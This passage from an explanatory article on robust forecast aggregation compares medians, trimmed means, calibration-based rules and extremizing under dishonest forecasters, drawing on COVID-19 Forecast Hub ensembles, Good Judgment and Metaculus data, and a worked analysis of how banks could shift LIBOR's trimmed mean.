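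The regret depends on the liars' share but not on the size of the panel. A panel of 1,000 with 200 liars has the same worst case as a panel of ten with two, because the honest 800 could err in blocs of the same proportions. This worst case is very pessimistic. If the honest forecasters' errors were independent, about 640 of the 1,000 would say yes when the event was going to happen and about 360 when it wasn't, and the organizer could almost always tell the two cases apart. Larger panels are safer only to the extent that their honest members make different mistakes.

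### How much the organizer has to know

Both rules require k. Guo and Kong show that a wrong guess raises the trimmed mean's regret roughly in proportion to the size of the mistake. In the example, discarding two answers from each end gives an absolute-error regret of 0.267. Discarding one gives 0.325, discarding three gives 0.320, and the plain mean gives 0.360. Guessing slightly too low or too high therefore raises regret by about the same amount, and even a rough guess is better than assuming that everyone is honest.

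To use the squared-error rule, the organizer must also know the base rate and the honest forecasters' accuracy. If she knows the base rate but not the accuracy, she gets the best guarantee by reporting the base rate and ignoring the panel. If she knows neither, she gets it by always forecasting 0.5. Both results hold even if nobody is lying. In practice, the organizer has to estimate accuracy from past questions, and a liar can distort that estimate by answering them honestly.

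In their image-classifier test, Guo and Kong estimated the base rate and accuracy from the training pictures. They trained each classifier on 20,000 of 50,000 pictures to recognize one class of picture, such as cats. The classifiers were right about 85% of the time. Against liars who always contradicted the honest majority, the squared-error rule had lower regret than a majority vote or a plain mean. The majority vote came close, while the mean got much worse as the number of liars grew. When there were only a few liars and they answered at random, the mean did better than the squared-error rule, which was too cautious.

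We can't learn much about the worst case from the test. A majority vote did well because the honest classifiers were accurate and seldom made the same mistake in large enough numbers to change the result. In the theory's worst case, their mistakes would coincide.

### When forecasters report probabilities

The theorems cover yes/no answers, so they don't prove that a trimmed mean is the best way to combine probabilities. If we count every forecast above 0.5 as a yes, the earlier panel of ten has eight yeses, and the squared-error rule returns 0.733 if honest forecasters are right 80% of the time. That result is close to the median of 0.725, but converting forecasts to yes/no answers treats an honest 0.60 and an honest 0.90 as the same.

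The worst case is far worse if forecasters still report probabilities but the honest ones can differ in how much they know. Guo and Kong consider a panel in which one honest forecaster knows the truth and the others know only that the base rate is 50%. The informed forecaster says 1 if the event will happen and 0 if it won't, a single liar says the opposite, and everyone else says 0.5. The organizer sees the same set of numbers either way, so she can't do better than forecasting 0.5, and her regret is 0.25. One liar is enough to cause this, however many honest forecasters there are. For an event with m possible outcomes, m − 1 liars are enough.

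Without the liar, the organizer could follow anyone on this panel who was certain. The yes/no model excludes the problem by assuming that all honest forecasters are equally accurate, so that no one person's answer is decisive. Guo and Kong quantify the problem with S, the largest change that k reports can make to the omniscient expert's forecast. The regret is at most S², and it is at least αS²/4 if every set of honest reports that can occur has a probability of at least α. A panel is therefore harder to protect when a few members might hold most of the evidence than when the evidence is spread widely. When choosing the panel, the organizer can spread the evidence by giving several people access to each important source.

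### Assuming only that forecasts are calibrated

Some recent work makes an assumption about forecasters' records instead of their information. A forecaster is calibrated if events she gives probability p happen a fraction p of the time. In *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts*, Guo, Li and Mu (2026) ask what an organizer can guarantee if she knows only that every forecaster is calibrated.

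Sometimes she can deduce a great deal. In their example, two forecasters predict rain over a long period:

| | First third | Middle third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Forecaster 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Frequency of rain implied by both | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

Forecaster 2's record means that in the first third of the period, it rains on two thirds of the days. Forecaster 1's record means that in the first two thirds of the period, it rains on one third of the days. Both give the same number of rainy days, so it never rains in the middle third. Averaging the forecasts would give a 1/3 chance of rain on those days.

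In other cases, calibration narrows down the true probability much less. Tang and Zhang (2026), in *Refinement as a Service*, describe four equally common types of web user and two calibrated predictors of whether they will click on an advertisement. One predictor gives 0.3 for types A and B and 0.7 for C and D, while the other gives 0.4 for A and C and 0.6 for B and D. The true click rate for type A could be anything from 0 to 0.4, and neither predictor can use the other to improve its own forecasts.

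Guo and colleagues therefore look for the decision rule with the highest payoff in the worst case consistent with calibration. If the forecasters are perfectly calibrated, this rule guarantees at least as much as following the best single forecaster. An organizer who knew how the forecasters got their information could do better, though in one example only slightly (an average of 1.67 a day instead of 1.64).

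Calibration rules out crude, repeated lying, since someone who keeps saying 0.01 about events that often happen isn't calibrated. But assuming calibration when it doesn't hold can lead to very bad decisions. Suppose Forecaster 2 in the rain example is lying, and it never rains in the first third but rains on two thirds of the days in the middle third. Forecaster 1 is still perfectly calibrated. The organizer makes the same deduction as before, so she prepares for rain throughout the first third and leaves her umbrella at home in the middle third.

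Calibration also allows two kinds of sabotage. A forecaster who always reports the base rate is calibrated, so an expert can withhold everything she knows and still be calibrated. A calibrated forecaster can also assign a probability of 0.01 to each of a hundred events, one of which happens, even if that one is the hurricane. Guo and colleagues' guarantee doesn't prevent this, because it covers the total payoff over many days, with the same stakes each day.

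## What do robust rules cost when everyone is honest?

Because the panel's eight honest forecasts are symmetric around 0.75, their mean, median and trimmed mean are all 0.75, and protecting against liars doesn't change the result. In general, though, a rule that discards some reports loses information, and an organizer who fears liars has to weigh that loss against the damage liars might do.

### Efficiency

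Suppose each forecaster's estimate equals the right answer plus an independent, normally distributed error with variance σ². The mean of n estimates then has an error variance of σ²/n. The median's is about πσ²/(2n) when n is large, or 1.57 times as much, so the median of 157 estimates is about as precise as the mean of 100. The median's efficiency relative to the mean is therefore 1/1.57, or about 64%, the figure given in the course notes *Trimmed and Winsorized Means*. The loss is smaller in a panel of ten, where the median's variance is 38% greater than the mean's. For probabilities, this calculation suits log-odds best, because log-odds have no upper or lower limit.

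Light trimming is much cheaper. The table shows how many forecasters each rule needs, in a large panel, to match the mean of 100.

| Rule | Normal errors | Double exponential errors |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 100 | 100 |
| Trimmed mean, 5% from each end | 103 | 83 |
| Trimmed mean, 10% from each end | 106 | 75 |
| Trimmed mean, 20% from each end | 114 | 65 |
| Median | 157 | 50 |

The double exponential distribution has heavier tails than the normal. Errors of more than three standard deviations are about five times as common, which is enough to make the median more precise than the mean. Under the Cauchy distribution, whose tails are heavier still, the mean of a thousand estimates is no more precise than a single estimate, while the median keeps improving as the panel grows. Honest probabilities can't be that far off, because they lie between 0 and 1, but forecasts of deaths or profits can.

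The best amount of trimming therefore depends on how often honest people make huge errors, which the organizer seldom knows. Sawilowsky cites simulations in which most errors were normally distributed but a few were much larger. The best trim was 16% from each end for ten estimates and 9% for twenty, both fewer than two estimates per end. With double exponential or Cauchy errors, the best trim was 34% to 40% from each end, which makes the trimmed mean close to a median.

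If honest forecasters share some of their errors, these figures overstate how much accuracy a median loses. Suppose half of each forecaster's error variance comes from a mistake shared by all ten. No rule can average that part away, so the mean's error variance is 0.55σ² and the median's is 0.57σ², only 3.5% higher.

### Trimming economic forecasts

Jose and Winkler (2008), in *Simple robust averages of forecasts*, tested trimmed and winsorized means against the plain mean. A trimmed mean discards the most extreme reports, while a winsorized mean replaces them with the nearest remaining ones. In the panel of ten with two liars at 0.01, winsorizing two reports at each end changes both lies to 0.60 and gives 0.705, close to the trimmed mean of 0.708.

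Jose and Winkler found that, in their data, moderate trimming and winsorizing were both slightly more accurate than the mean, with less risk of a large error. They recommend trimming 10% to 30% of the forecasts or winsorizing 15% to 45%, and doing more of either when the forecasters disagree more. The two methods performed about equally well.

The mean did best in a smaller comparison, over five questions in Steinhardt and Jagadeesan's class. It beat 92% of the students, while the trimmed mean beat 86% and the median beat 68%. Five questions are too few for a firm conclusion, but the normal-error calculation predicts the same order.

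Trimming can also correct a fault in the mean when forecasters give whole probability distributions. Suppose five economists forecast inflation, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, and their central forecasts are 1%, 2%, 2%, 2% and 3%. The average of their distributions has a standard deviation of 0.81 percentage points, because it includes their disagreement as well as each one's uncertainty. If each economist is well calibrated, the average is likely to be underconfident. Removing the distributions centred on 1% and 3% brings the standard deviation back to 0.5.

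Jose, Grushka-Cockayne and Lichtendahl (2014), in *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem*, propose this kind of trimming for diverse crowds. If the forecasters are overconfident and mostly agree, it makes matters worse, and Jose and colleagues suggest discarding the middle forecasts instead. They found that trimming could beat the plain average on data from the US and European Surveys of Professional Forecasters. Discarding the middle forecasts would be a terrible defense against liars, however, because it keeps the extreme reports.

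### The COVID-19 Forecast Hub

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub tested these rules on a much larger scale. From April 2020, dozens of teams sent it weekly forecasts of deaths, and later of cases, for each state. Each forecast was a set of quantiles, such as the number that deaths had a 95% chance of staying below. The Hub combined the forecasts one quantile at a time, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published the results.

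The Hub first combined forecasts by taking their mean, and its organizers removed outliers by eye. Teams sometimes submitted wild forecasts because of software errors, bad assumptions or odd data (Ray, Brooks and colleagues, 2022, *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*). In July 2020 the organizers switched to a median. In February 2021, a spike in Ohio's reported deaths led some models to produce forecasts that were far too high, and the mean would have failed badly that week. In most weeks, though, the mean and the median scored about the same, so the median's advantage came largely from avoiding occasional very bad forecasts.

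*Interval forecasts of weekly incident and cumulative COVID-19 mortality* (Taylor and Taylor, 2022) compared the rules over about 18 months, using a proper score for interval forecasts. The table shows how much better each rule scored than the mean, averaged over the states and the national total.

| Rule | Weekly deaths | Cumulative deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 7% | 43% |
| Symmetric trimming | 4% | 40% |
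| Weights based on past scores | 4% | 23% |

For weekly deaths nationwide, the median was 2% worse than the mean over the whole period and 9% worse in the second half. These figures show roughly how much accuracy a robust rule loses when wild forecasts are rare. The 43% figure for cumulative deaths, by contrast, reflects outliers. When Taylor and Taylor used only compartmental models, which track how people move between states such as susceptible and infected, the mean did almost as well as the median. An organizer who can screen out faulty contributors in advance needs a robust rule much less.

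Giving more weight to teams with good records did not consistently improve on a plain median. Brooks, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing ensemble approaches for short-term probabilistic COVID-19 forecasts in the U.S*, found that a plain median was competitive with a mean whose weights they refitted to the latest four weeks of data. Later, Ray and colleagues tried weighted combinations of the ten models with the best scores over the previous 12 weeks. From May 2021 to March 2022, these beat the plain median for deaths but did worse for cases. The Hub adopted a weighted median for deaths in November 2021, and two months later it capped any one model's weight at 30%.

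European data give less support to weighting. *The influence of ensemble size and composition* (Becker, Sherratt and colleagues, 2026) studied forecasts for five countries and found that choosing the best recent performers, with or without extra weight, rarely improved substantially on the plain median of all models. The paper advises organizers to collect about four to six models and take an unweighted median.

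The Hub's experience is good evidence that a median protects against accidents, but weaker evidence that it protects against liars, because a liar can adapt to the rule and a software error can't. Death counts also have no upper limit, so one extreme forecast can distort their mean much more than it could distort a mean of probabilities.

### The outlier who knows something

A combined forecast is reliable partly because it sticks to the middle, but this also has drawbacks. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) compared 28 models, including the Hub's combined forecast. The combined forecast had the best average score, with 39% less error than a baseline that projected the latest count forward. But it ranked first less often than any other model, and it tended to be too low when deaths were rising.

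The middle forecast is likely to be wrong when only one or two forecasters have noticed a change. In July 2021, a model called Karlen-pypm was the only one at the Hub to predict rapid growth in cases at the start of the Delta wave, and it had the best score by a wide margin. A few weeks later it was still predicting growth as the wave began to fade, and it had the worst score. According to Ray and colleagues, no more than two forecasters ever accurately predicted the growth in cases at the start of a new wave. The few correct forecasts of explosive growth looked much like others that turned out to be wrong, so an automatic outlier filter could easily have removed the best forecasts along with the worst.

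The same problem arises on a panel of ten. Suppose a city wants to know whether a new bridge will open by the end of the year. Nine members have read the public construction schedule and say 0.60, 0.65, 0.70, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90. The tenth says 0.01. There are two possible explanations:

- She has seen an unpublished inspection report that describes cracked girders. The bridge has a 1% chance of opening on time.
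- She has seen nothing new and agrees with the others that the chance is about 75%. But she runs the ferry, and the city will extend her contract if the combined forecast is low.

The city receives the same ten numbers either way, so each rule gives the same forecast in both cases. The table shows each rule's regret under the Brier score, compared with an organizer who knows which explanation is true.

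| Rule | Combined forecast | Regret if she is informed | Regret if she is lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.750 | 0.548 | 0 |
| Trimmed mean, two from each end | 0.733 | 0.523 | 0.0003 |
| Mean | 0.676 | 0.444 | 0.005 |
| Average of log-odds | 0.643 | 0.401 | 0.011 |
| Copy the outlier | 0.010 | 0 | 0.548 |

All four standard rules do well if she is lying and terribly if she is informed. The mean and the log-odds average do slightly better than the other two if she is informed, but they still give the city a forecast that the bridge will probably open on time.

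The best forecast depends on how likely she is to be informed. If that probability is w and the only alternative is that she is lying, the forecast with the lowest expected Brier score is

0.75 − 0.74w.

The median is therefore the best choice only if w is zero. The mean beats the median whenever w is above 5%, and it is the best choice if w is 10%.

To estimate w, the city has to compare how often members have decisive evidence with how often they lie. Suppose that on questions like this one, a member has decisive evidence 4% of the time. If the other nine are right to say 0.75, that evidence will point to a delay in only a quarter of those cases, or 1% of the time. If the member also lies 1% of the time to lower the forecast, then w is 50% and the best forecast is 0.38. None of the rules in the table gives a forecast close to that.

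### Telling the two apart

The simplest remedy is to ask for reasons. If the tenth member can produce the inspection report, the others can read it and revise their forecasts. Once five of the nine have moved to 0.01, the median is 0.01. The median works well once a majority has seen the evidence, so the organizer should have members share what they know before they submit final forecasts. A liar has no evidence to share unless she forges it. But an honest member may be unable to reveal a confidential source, and the others may be unable to check what she shows them.

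The organizer can also ask people how much their opinion would change if they knew what others know, instead of asking how confident they are. The blog post *Wanted*, which discusses lessons from a forecasting research program, recommends this question. Someone who has read the inspection report can honestly answer "hardly at all", while someone who has misread the schedule may have second thoughts. This helps separate informed members from careless ones, but a liar can give whichever answer suits her.

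Records are most useful if they cover earlier disagreements. Suppose the tenth member has gone against the panel in this way on five unrelated questions, and each time the panel said 0.75 and the event didn't happen. If the panel's forecasts were calibrated and she had no special information, the chance of this would be 0.25⁵, or about one in a thousand. But few people have a long history of dissenting alone, and the city learns much less from a good record on easy questions, because anyone can build one by agreeing with the others.

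The city can also consider what she would gain or lose by lying. Suppose it pays members a bonus that shrinks by $20,000 for each point of Brier score. Saying 0.01 costs her nothing if she has seen the report, but it costs her about $11,000 on average if she believes the probability is 0.75. A ferry contract is probably worth more than that. Learning that she runs the ferry should make the city more suspicious, but it doesn't prove she is lying, because a ferry operator is also more likely than most people to have heard about cracks in the bridge.

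## Should a combined forecast be made more extreme if someone may be lying?

Means, medians and trimmed means never go outside the range of the reports. If all ten members of a panel say 0.9, each of these rules returns 0.9, even if each member relied on a different piece of evidence. Extremizing corrects for this by moving the combined forecast further from 50%, or from some other baseline. It often makes honest panels more accurate, but it can also multiply the effect of a lie.

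### Why averages are too timid

In *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters*, Satopää imagines two doctors who each give a patient a 0.9 chance of being healthy. One has seen only an MRI scan and the other only a blood test. Anyone who had seen both results would be more confident than either doctor. If half of such patients are healthy and the tests err independently, the combined odds that the patient is healthy are 9 × 9 = 81 to 1, a probability of 0.988. If 80% of such patients are healthy, the probability is 0.953. If both doctors had read the same scan, the probability would be 0.9, and averaging their forecasts would be right.

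Satopää proves that nearly all averages have this fault. If the forecasters are calibrated, have finite information and sometimes disagree, any rule that stays strictly between the lowest and highest reports when they differ fails to use all the information in them. For example, suppose the highest forecast either doctor ever gives is 0.9. Of the patients to whom the first doctor gives 0.9, 90% turn out to be healthy, so a good combined forecast has to average 0.9 over those patients. An average of the two doctors' reports can't do that, because it is never above 0.9 and falls below it whenever the second doctor gives a lower forecast.

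Satopää also describes two people forecasting whether a die will show an even number. One knows only whether it shows a 1, and the other knows only whether it shows a 6. If it shows neither, they say 0.6 and 0.4, and the right combination is 0.5. If it shows a 6, they say 0.6 and 1, and the right combination is 1. The ideal rule for these honest forecasters would let a liar fully control the combined forecast by claiming to be certain.

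Baron, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2014) point out in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* that random errors, as well as differences in information, pull a mean forecast toward 0.5. This happens because a forecast near 0 or 1 has more room to err toward the middle of the scale than toward the end. For example, if the evidence supports 0.98 and three people say 0.87, 0.98 and 0.997, their mean is 0.95. The median avoids this problem, and the average of log-odds arguably does too. But all three rules give forecasts too close to 0.5 when people hedge because they know they have seen only part of the evidence.

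In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found the same limitation in data from geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Simple averaging improved accuracy almost entirely by reducing noise, while more complex methods also extracted more information from the forecasts.

### The formula

The usual way to make a combined forecast more extreme is to multiply its log-odds by a factor d, which is the same as raising the odds to the power d. With d = 1.5, odds of 3 to 1 become 5.2 to 1, so a forecast of 0.75 becomes 0.839. A factor of 1 changes nothing, and a factor below 1 moves the forecast toward 0.5. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017) ask when this "anti-extremizing" is appropriate in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*.

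A baseline of 0.5 makes little sense if most events of a given kind don't happen. A more general formula starts from the log-odds b of a historical base rate. If m is the combined log-odds, the result is

b + d(m − b).

Suppose 36% of similar events have happened and the panel's combined forecast is 0.45. With d = 1.5, extremizing away from 0.5 lowers the forecast to 0.43, but extremizing away from the base rate raises it to 0.50. The second method makes more sense if the forecasters started from 36% and their evidence moved them up.

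The right factor depends on how much of the evidence the forecasters share. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) describes a coin whose chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1, all equally likely. Two experts each see one toss. An expert who sees heads estimates the chance at 2/3, but someone who saw both tosses land heads would estimate it at 3/4. Moving the experts' average 1.5 times as far from 1/2 gives exactly the right answer. With k experts who each see a separate toss, the right factor is 3k/(k + 2), or 2.4 for eight experts. If they all see the same toss, the right factor is 1.

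### A guarantee for honest experts

Neyman and Roughgarden look for a factor that works reasonably well however much the experts' evidence overlaps. To score a rule, they measure how much it reduces squared error compared with always giving the baseline. They then divide that by the reduction that someone with all the experts' evidence would achieve.

No rule can guarantee anything without restrictions on the evidence, so the guarantees in the table assume diminishing returns, in a form called projective substitutes. The condition applies to any two groups of experts, where the first predicts what the second believes. If both groups then learn one more expert's evidence, the first group's expected error must not increase. The table shows the share of the possible improvement that is guaranteed under this condition.

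| Experts | Plain mean | Upper limit for any rule that ignores the baseline | Mean, extremized away from the baseline | Factor d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70.6% | 70.6% | 76.0% | 1.29 |
| 5 | 33.6% | 36.0% | 41.2% | 1.53 |
| 10 | 17.7% | 19.0% | 23.1% | 1.62 |

The factor approaches √3, or about 1.73, as the number of experts grows. It is a compromise between the case where experts have different information and the case where they share it. Suppose ten experts forecast the total of ten independent numbers, each with an expected value of zero, and each expert knows a different one. Each forecasts her own number because she expects the others to be zero, so the right answer is ten times the mean forecast. If all ten have the same information, the right answer is the mean itself.

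The theorem is about estimates of quantities such as GDP growth, and its proof doesn't cover applying it to log-odds. The theorem also assumes that every expert is honest.

### Tests on real forecasts

Much of the evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting study run with IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, from 2011 to 2015. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) used forecasts of 69 events by more than 1,300 experts. Their formula, which has one adjustable parameter, beat several widely used rules for combining forecasts.

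In *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean*, Powell, Satopää and colleagues analyzed 462 of the project's events, with about 500 forecasters for each. The mean forecast was on the correct side of 0.5 for 91% of the events, so more confidence usually helped. Extremizing the mean by a factor of about 3 cut its Brier score from 0.098 to 0.061. But a plain average of log-odds scored 0.063, so most of the gain was available without extremizing. Extremizing also raised the standard deviation of the scores from 0.095 to 0.169, because it made the occasional mistakes larger.

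Sevilla (2021), in *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, tested the rules on 899 resolved yes/no questions from Metaculus. The table gives each rule's score when newer forecasts count for more, as they do on Metaculus, and when all forecasts count equally. Log scores closer to 0 are better.

| Rule | Brier, newer count more | Brier, equal weights | Log, newer count more | Log, equal weights |
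|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds average, extremized away from 36% | 0.106 | 0.120 | −0.340 | −0.377 |
| Log-odds average, extremized away from 50% | 0.111 | 0.126 | −0.351 | −0.393 |
| Log-odds average, factor fitted to these questions | 0.111 | 0.126 | −0.350 | −0.391 |
| Mean, factor fitted to these questions | 0.112 | 0.127 | −0.355 | −0.399 |
| Log-odds average | 0.116 | 0.130 | −0.370 | −0.410 |
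| Median | 0.121 | 0.134 | −0.381 | −0.418 |
| Mean | 0.122 | 0.138 | −0.392 | −0.439 |

The first two rows use Neyman and Roughgarden's factor, which did as well as the fitted factors of 1.5 to 1.6 even though Sevilla did not fit it to the data. The top row has an unfair advantage because it uses 36%, the share of these same questions that resolved "yes", which nobody could have known beforehand. Giving newer forecasts more weight improved the log-odds average's Brier score by 0.014, while extremizing away from 50% improved it by only about 0.005.

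Critics reply that a factor fitted to old questions may not suit new ones. Unless the old forecasts were perfectly calibrated, some factor will improve them in hindsight. Metaculus forecasters were clearly underconfident before 2020 but much less so in the next two years, so a factor that suited the early questions would have been too large for the later ones. One critic kept refitting the factor to the latest 100 questions and found that, over about 200 recent questions, the result was almost indistinguishable from a plain log-odds average. Forecasters who can see each other's numbers also use some of each other's evidence before they report, which leaves less for extremizing to correct.

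### Extremizing after an attack

The next table applies a factor of 1.5 to the panel of ten from earlier sections. The clipped version limits reports to between 0.05 and 0.95 before averaging.

| Rule, then d = 1.5 | Honest eight only | Two liars at 0.01 | Two liars at 0.001 | Two liars at 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of log-odds | 0.853 | 0.507 | 0.340 | 0.970 |
| Average of clipped log-odds | 0.853 | 0.628 | 0.628 | 0.908 |
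| Mean | 0.839 | 0.650 | 0.648 | 0.889 |
| Trimmed mean, two from each end | 0.839 | 0.791 | 0.791 | 0.881 |
| Median | 0.839 | 0.811 | 0.811 | 0.865 |

When two liars report 0.001, extremizing makes the log-odds average worse, moving it from 0.391 to 0.340. But it improves the median, raising it from 0.725 to 0.811, close to the 0.839 that the honest members would get without the liars.

A short calculation shows when each of these happens. Let h be the honest members' combined log-odds, and suppose the liars lower this to m. An organizer who knew who was lying would report dh. If the organizer doesn't extremize, the result falls short of that by dh − m. If she does, it falls short by d(h − m). The first shortfall exceeds the second by

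(d − 1)m.

So when h is positive, extremizing helps if m is still positive and hurts if the liars have made m negative, which puts the combined forecast on the other side of 0.5.

To move the log-odds average across 0.5, liars who make up a fifth of the panel have to report log-odds more than four times as large as the honest average, in the opposite direction. In the panel, that means saying less than 0.009. A minority of liars can't move the median across 0.5 if every honest member is above 0.5. But if four honest members say 0.20 and four say 0.90, adding one liar who says 0.01 lowers the extremized median from 0.57 to 0.11.

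Extremizing is most useful when dishonest forecasters withhold what they know by answering 0.5 to every question. If they make up a share s of the panel, and the other members' average log-odds are h, the panel's average shrinks to (1 − s)h. Multiplying it by 1/(1 − s) restores h exactly. If two of ten members do this, the factor is 1.25.

Making the combined forecast more extreme is harmful when liars exaggerate what the honest members already believe. Two liars at 0.999 raise the extremized log-odds average from 0.853 to 0.970. If the event doesn't happen, the Brier score is 0.94 instead of 0.73. The median also limits this damage, but it still ends up slightly too high.

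Extremizing away from a base rate helps if the attacked forecast is still on the same side of the base rate as the honest forecast. With a base rate of 36%, extremizing raises the attacked log-odds average from 39.1% to 40.7%, whereas extremizing away from 50% lowers it to 34.0%. A low base rate therefore helps against liars who want a low forecast, but it makes things worse if they want a high one and have already pulled the forecast above the base rate.

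Extremizing multiplies the largest possible shift in log-odds by d, whatever the baseline. With Metaculus's limits and d = 1.5, changing two reports in ten can multiply or divide the odds from a log-odds average by about 63, compared with almost 16 without extremizing.

Letting disagreement determine the extremizing factor is risky. In a comment on Sevilla's post, one of the theorem's authors suspects that extremizing is less useful when forecasts vary little, since the forecasters probably share more information. That is reasonable for honest panels, but in the panel of ten, two liars at 0.01 raise the standard deviation of the log-odds from 0.55 to 2.36. A rule based on disagreement would then extremize more just when more caution is needed.

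### The order of operations

For a plain log-odds average, extremizing each report gives the same answer as extremizing only the result, because multiplying every number by 1.5 multiplies their average by 1.5. For the median of the attacked panel, the order changes the answer only from 0.811 to 0.810.

The order matters once the organizer clips the reports. With two liars at 0.001 and limits of 0.05 and 0.95, there are three possibilities:

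- If she averages the log-odds, extremizes the result and then clips it, she gets 0.340. Clipping does nothing, because the lies have already done their damage.
- If she clips the reports, averages them and then extremizes, she gets 0.628.
- If she extremizes each report, clips them all and then averages, she gets 0.687.

Extremizing before clipping works best here because it strengthens the honest reports while the lies stay at the 0.05 limit. It gives the same result as clipping the original reports to between 0.123 and 0.877, averaging them and then extremizing the average, so the extra protection comes from the narrower limits. But an honest member with good reason to say 0.99 then has no more influence than one who says 0.88.

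Turner and colleagues (2014), in *Forecast Aggregation via Recalibration*, also found an advantage in adjusting forecasts before combining them. The best of their simpler models corrected each person's forecasts and then averaged them in log-odds. Its Brier score was 26.7% better than a simple average's. But it still needs limits on how extreme reports can be, because it averages log-odds.

Trimming has to come before averaging for the same reason that clipping does. If we discard the two highest and two lowest reports from the attacked panel, average the other six in log-odds and extremize the result, we get 0.796.

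### Moving toward a minority

An ordinary extremized mean can't give extra weight to a few forecasters who know something the others don't, like the panel member who had read the bridge inspection report. Powell and colleagues try to detect such groups from the shape of the distribution of forecasts. If most people say about 0.3 and a few say 0.9, the distribution has a long tail on the high side, called positive skewness. A few very low forecasts produce negative skewness.

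Probabilities near 0 or 1 are naturally lopsided, so Powell and colleagues subtract the skewness of a standard smooth distribution (a beta distribution) with the same mean and variance. They call the remainder the excess skewness. The combined log-odds are then

a + b × (log-odds of the mean) + c × (cube root of the excess skewness).

They estimate a, b and c from past questions. A positive c moves the forecast toward the minority, and a negative c moves it away. c was positive for both the Good Judgment data and 500 general knowledge statements, with values of about −1, 4 and 2 for a, b and c.

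The adjustment had a Brier score of 0.046 on the Good Judgment questions, compared with 0.061 for ordinary extremizing, and 0.098 on the general knowledge statements, compared with 0.107. It can also move a forecast to the other side of 0.5, and on the Good Judgment questions it raised the share of forecasts on the correct side from 91% to 95%. Powell and colleagues suggest using it only with at least 30 past events and 30 forecasts per event.

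To see how liars could affect this rule, suppose there are eighty honest forecasters, ten for each honest member of the panel. The table uses the rounded values of a, b and c, and adds liars who forecast 0.01.

| Liars | Mean | Formula without the skewness term | Full formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.750 | 0.968 | 0.993 |
| 4 | 0.715 | 0.936 | 0.544 |
| 20 | 0.602 | 0.658 | 0.224 |

Four liars among 84 people hardly change the mean, but they almost halve the adjusted forecast. Only conspicuous lies have this effect. If twenty liars say 0.60 instead, the full formula still gives 0.990.

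Estimating c from past questions doesn't solve the problem. The estimate reflects how often past minorities were right, regardless of who was in them, so liars who join on the day of an important question benefit from the good record of earlier, honest dissenters.

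## What happened when banks gamed a trimmed mean?

For decades, the interest on many of the world's loans depended on a trimmed mean called the London Interbank Offered Rate, or LIBOR. It combined large banks' estimates of what they paid to borrow from each other without collateral. Lenders used it in mortgages and business loans, and traders used it in contracts that pay out when interest rates move. By mid-2018, about $400 trillion of contracts depended on it, according to figures cited in *Motives and Consequences of Libor Strategic Reporting* (Bonaldi, 2023). The banks that supplied the estimates held many of these contracts themselves, so they could profit by misreporting.

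### The rule and the stakes

Every working day, each bank on a fixed panel stated the rate at which it could borrow just before 11 a.m. in London. The US dollar panel had 16 banks until February 2011. The calculating agent discarded the four highest and four lowest submissions, averaged the other eight, and published the average along with every bank's submission. Euribor, a similar rate for euros, had a panel of about 40 banks and excluded the highest 15% and lowest 15% of submissions.

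The banks' submissions were judgments, and outsiders could seldom check them. Youle (2014) explains in *Essays on Libor Manipulation* that banks had largely switched to other kinds of borrowing, so there were few actual loans to compare with the submissions. Outsiders also couldn't check the submissions against a later event, as they can with a weather forecast.

Traders measure interest rates in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. A Barclays trader quoted in the Financial Services Authority's *Final Notice* (2012), the British regulator's findings against the bank, had about $80 billion of contracts whose payments depended on a single day's three-month rate. One basis point on that sum for three months is worth $2 million. Deutsche Bank calculated in September 2008 that it stood to gain or lose €68 million for each basis point, as Eisl, Jankowitsch and Subrahmanyam (2013)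 report in *Are Interest Rate Fixings Fixed?*

### A discarded lie still moves the rate

A single bank could move a trimmed mean, even though the rule discards extreme submissions. Eisl and colleagues describe the belief that it could not as a common misconception. The table uses the 16 real submissions for the three-month dollar rate on December 17, 2007, which Youle reproduces. Some may have been false, but the example assumes they were all honest. The second row shows what would have happened if the bank at 5.03% had submitted 4.85% instead.

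| | Four highest (discarded) | Middle eight (averaged) | Four lowest (discarded) | LIBOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As submitted | 5.03, 4.98, 4.97, 4.97 | 4.95, 4.95, 4.95, 4.94, 4.94, 4.94, 4.93, 4.93 | 4.92, 4.92, 4.91, 4.90 | 4.94125 |
| 5.03 changed to 4.85 | 4.98, 4.97, 4.97, 4.95 | 4.95, 4.95, 4.94, 4.94, 4.94, 4.93, 4.93, 4.92 | 4.92, 4.91, 4.90, 4.85 | 4.93750 |

The rule discards this bank's submission whether or not the bank lies. But the lie takes one of the four discarded places at the bottom, which brings a 4.92 into the average, and frees one at the top, which takes a 4.95 out. The rate falls by 0.375 basis points, worth $750,000 to the trader with $80 billion of contracts.

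The bank could have had the same effect by submitting 4.92. A bank that fears detection should therefore submit no lower than the fourth-lowest of the other submissions. Youle tested for this and found that submissions clustered around that cutoff more than the banks' borrowing costs could plausibly explain, especially before the financial crisis.

The next table shows how many basis points the rate falls if several banks coordinate. The bank with the highest submission lies first, then the second highest, and so on.

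| Banks lying | Plain mean, lies at 4.85 | LIBOR rule, lies at 4.85 | LIBOR rule, lies at 4.00 | Median, either lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.13 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.94 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 2.69 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 3.44 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.50 |
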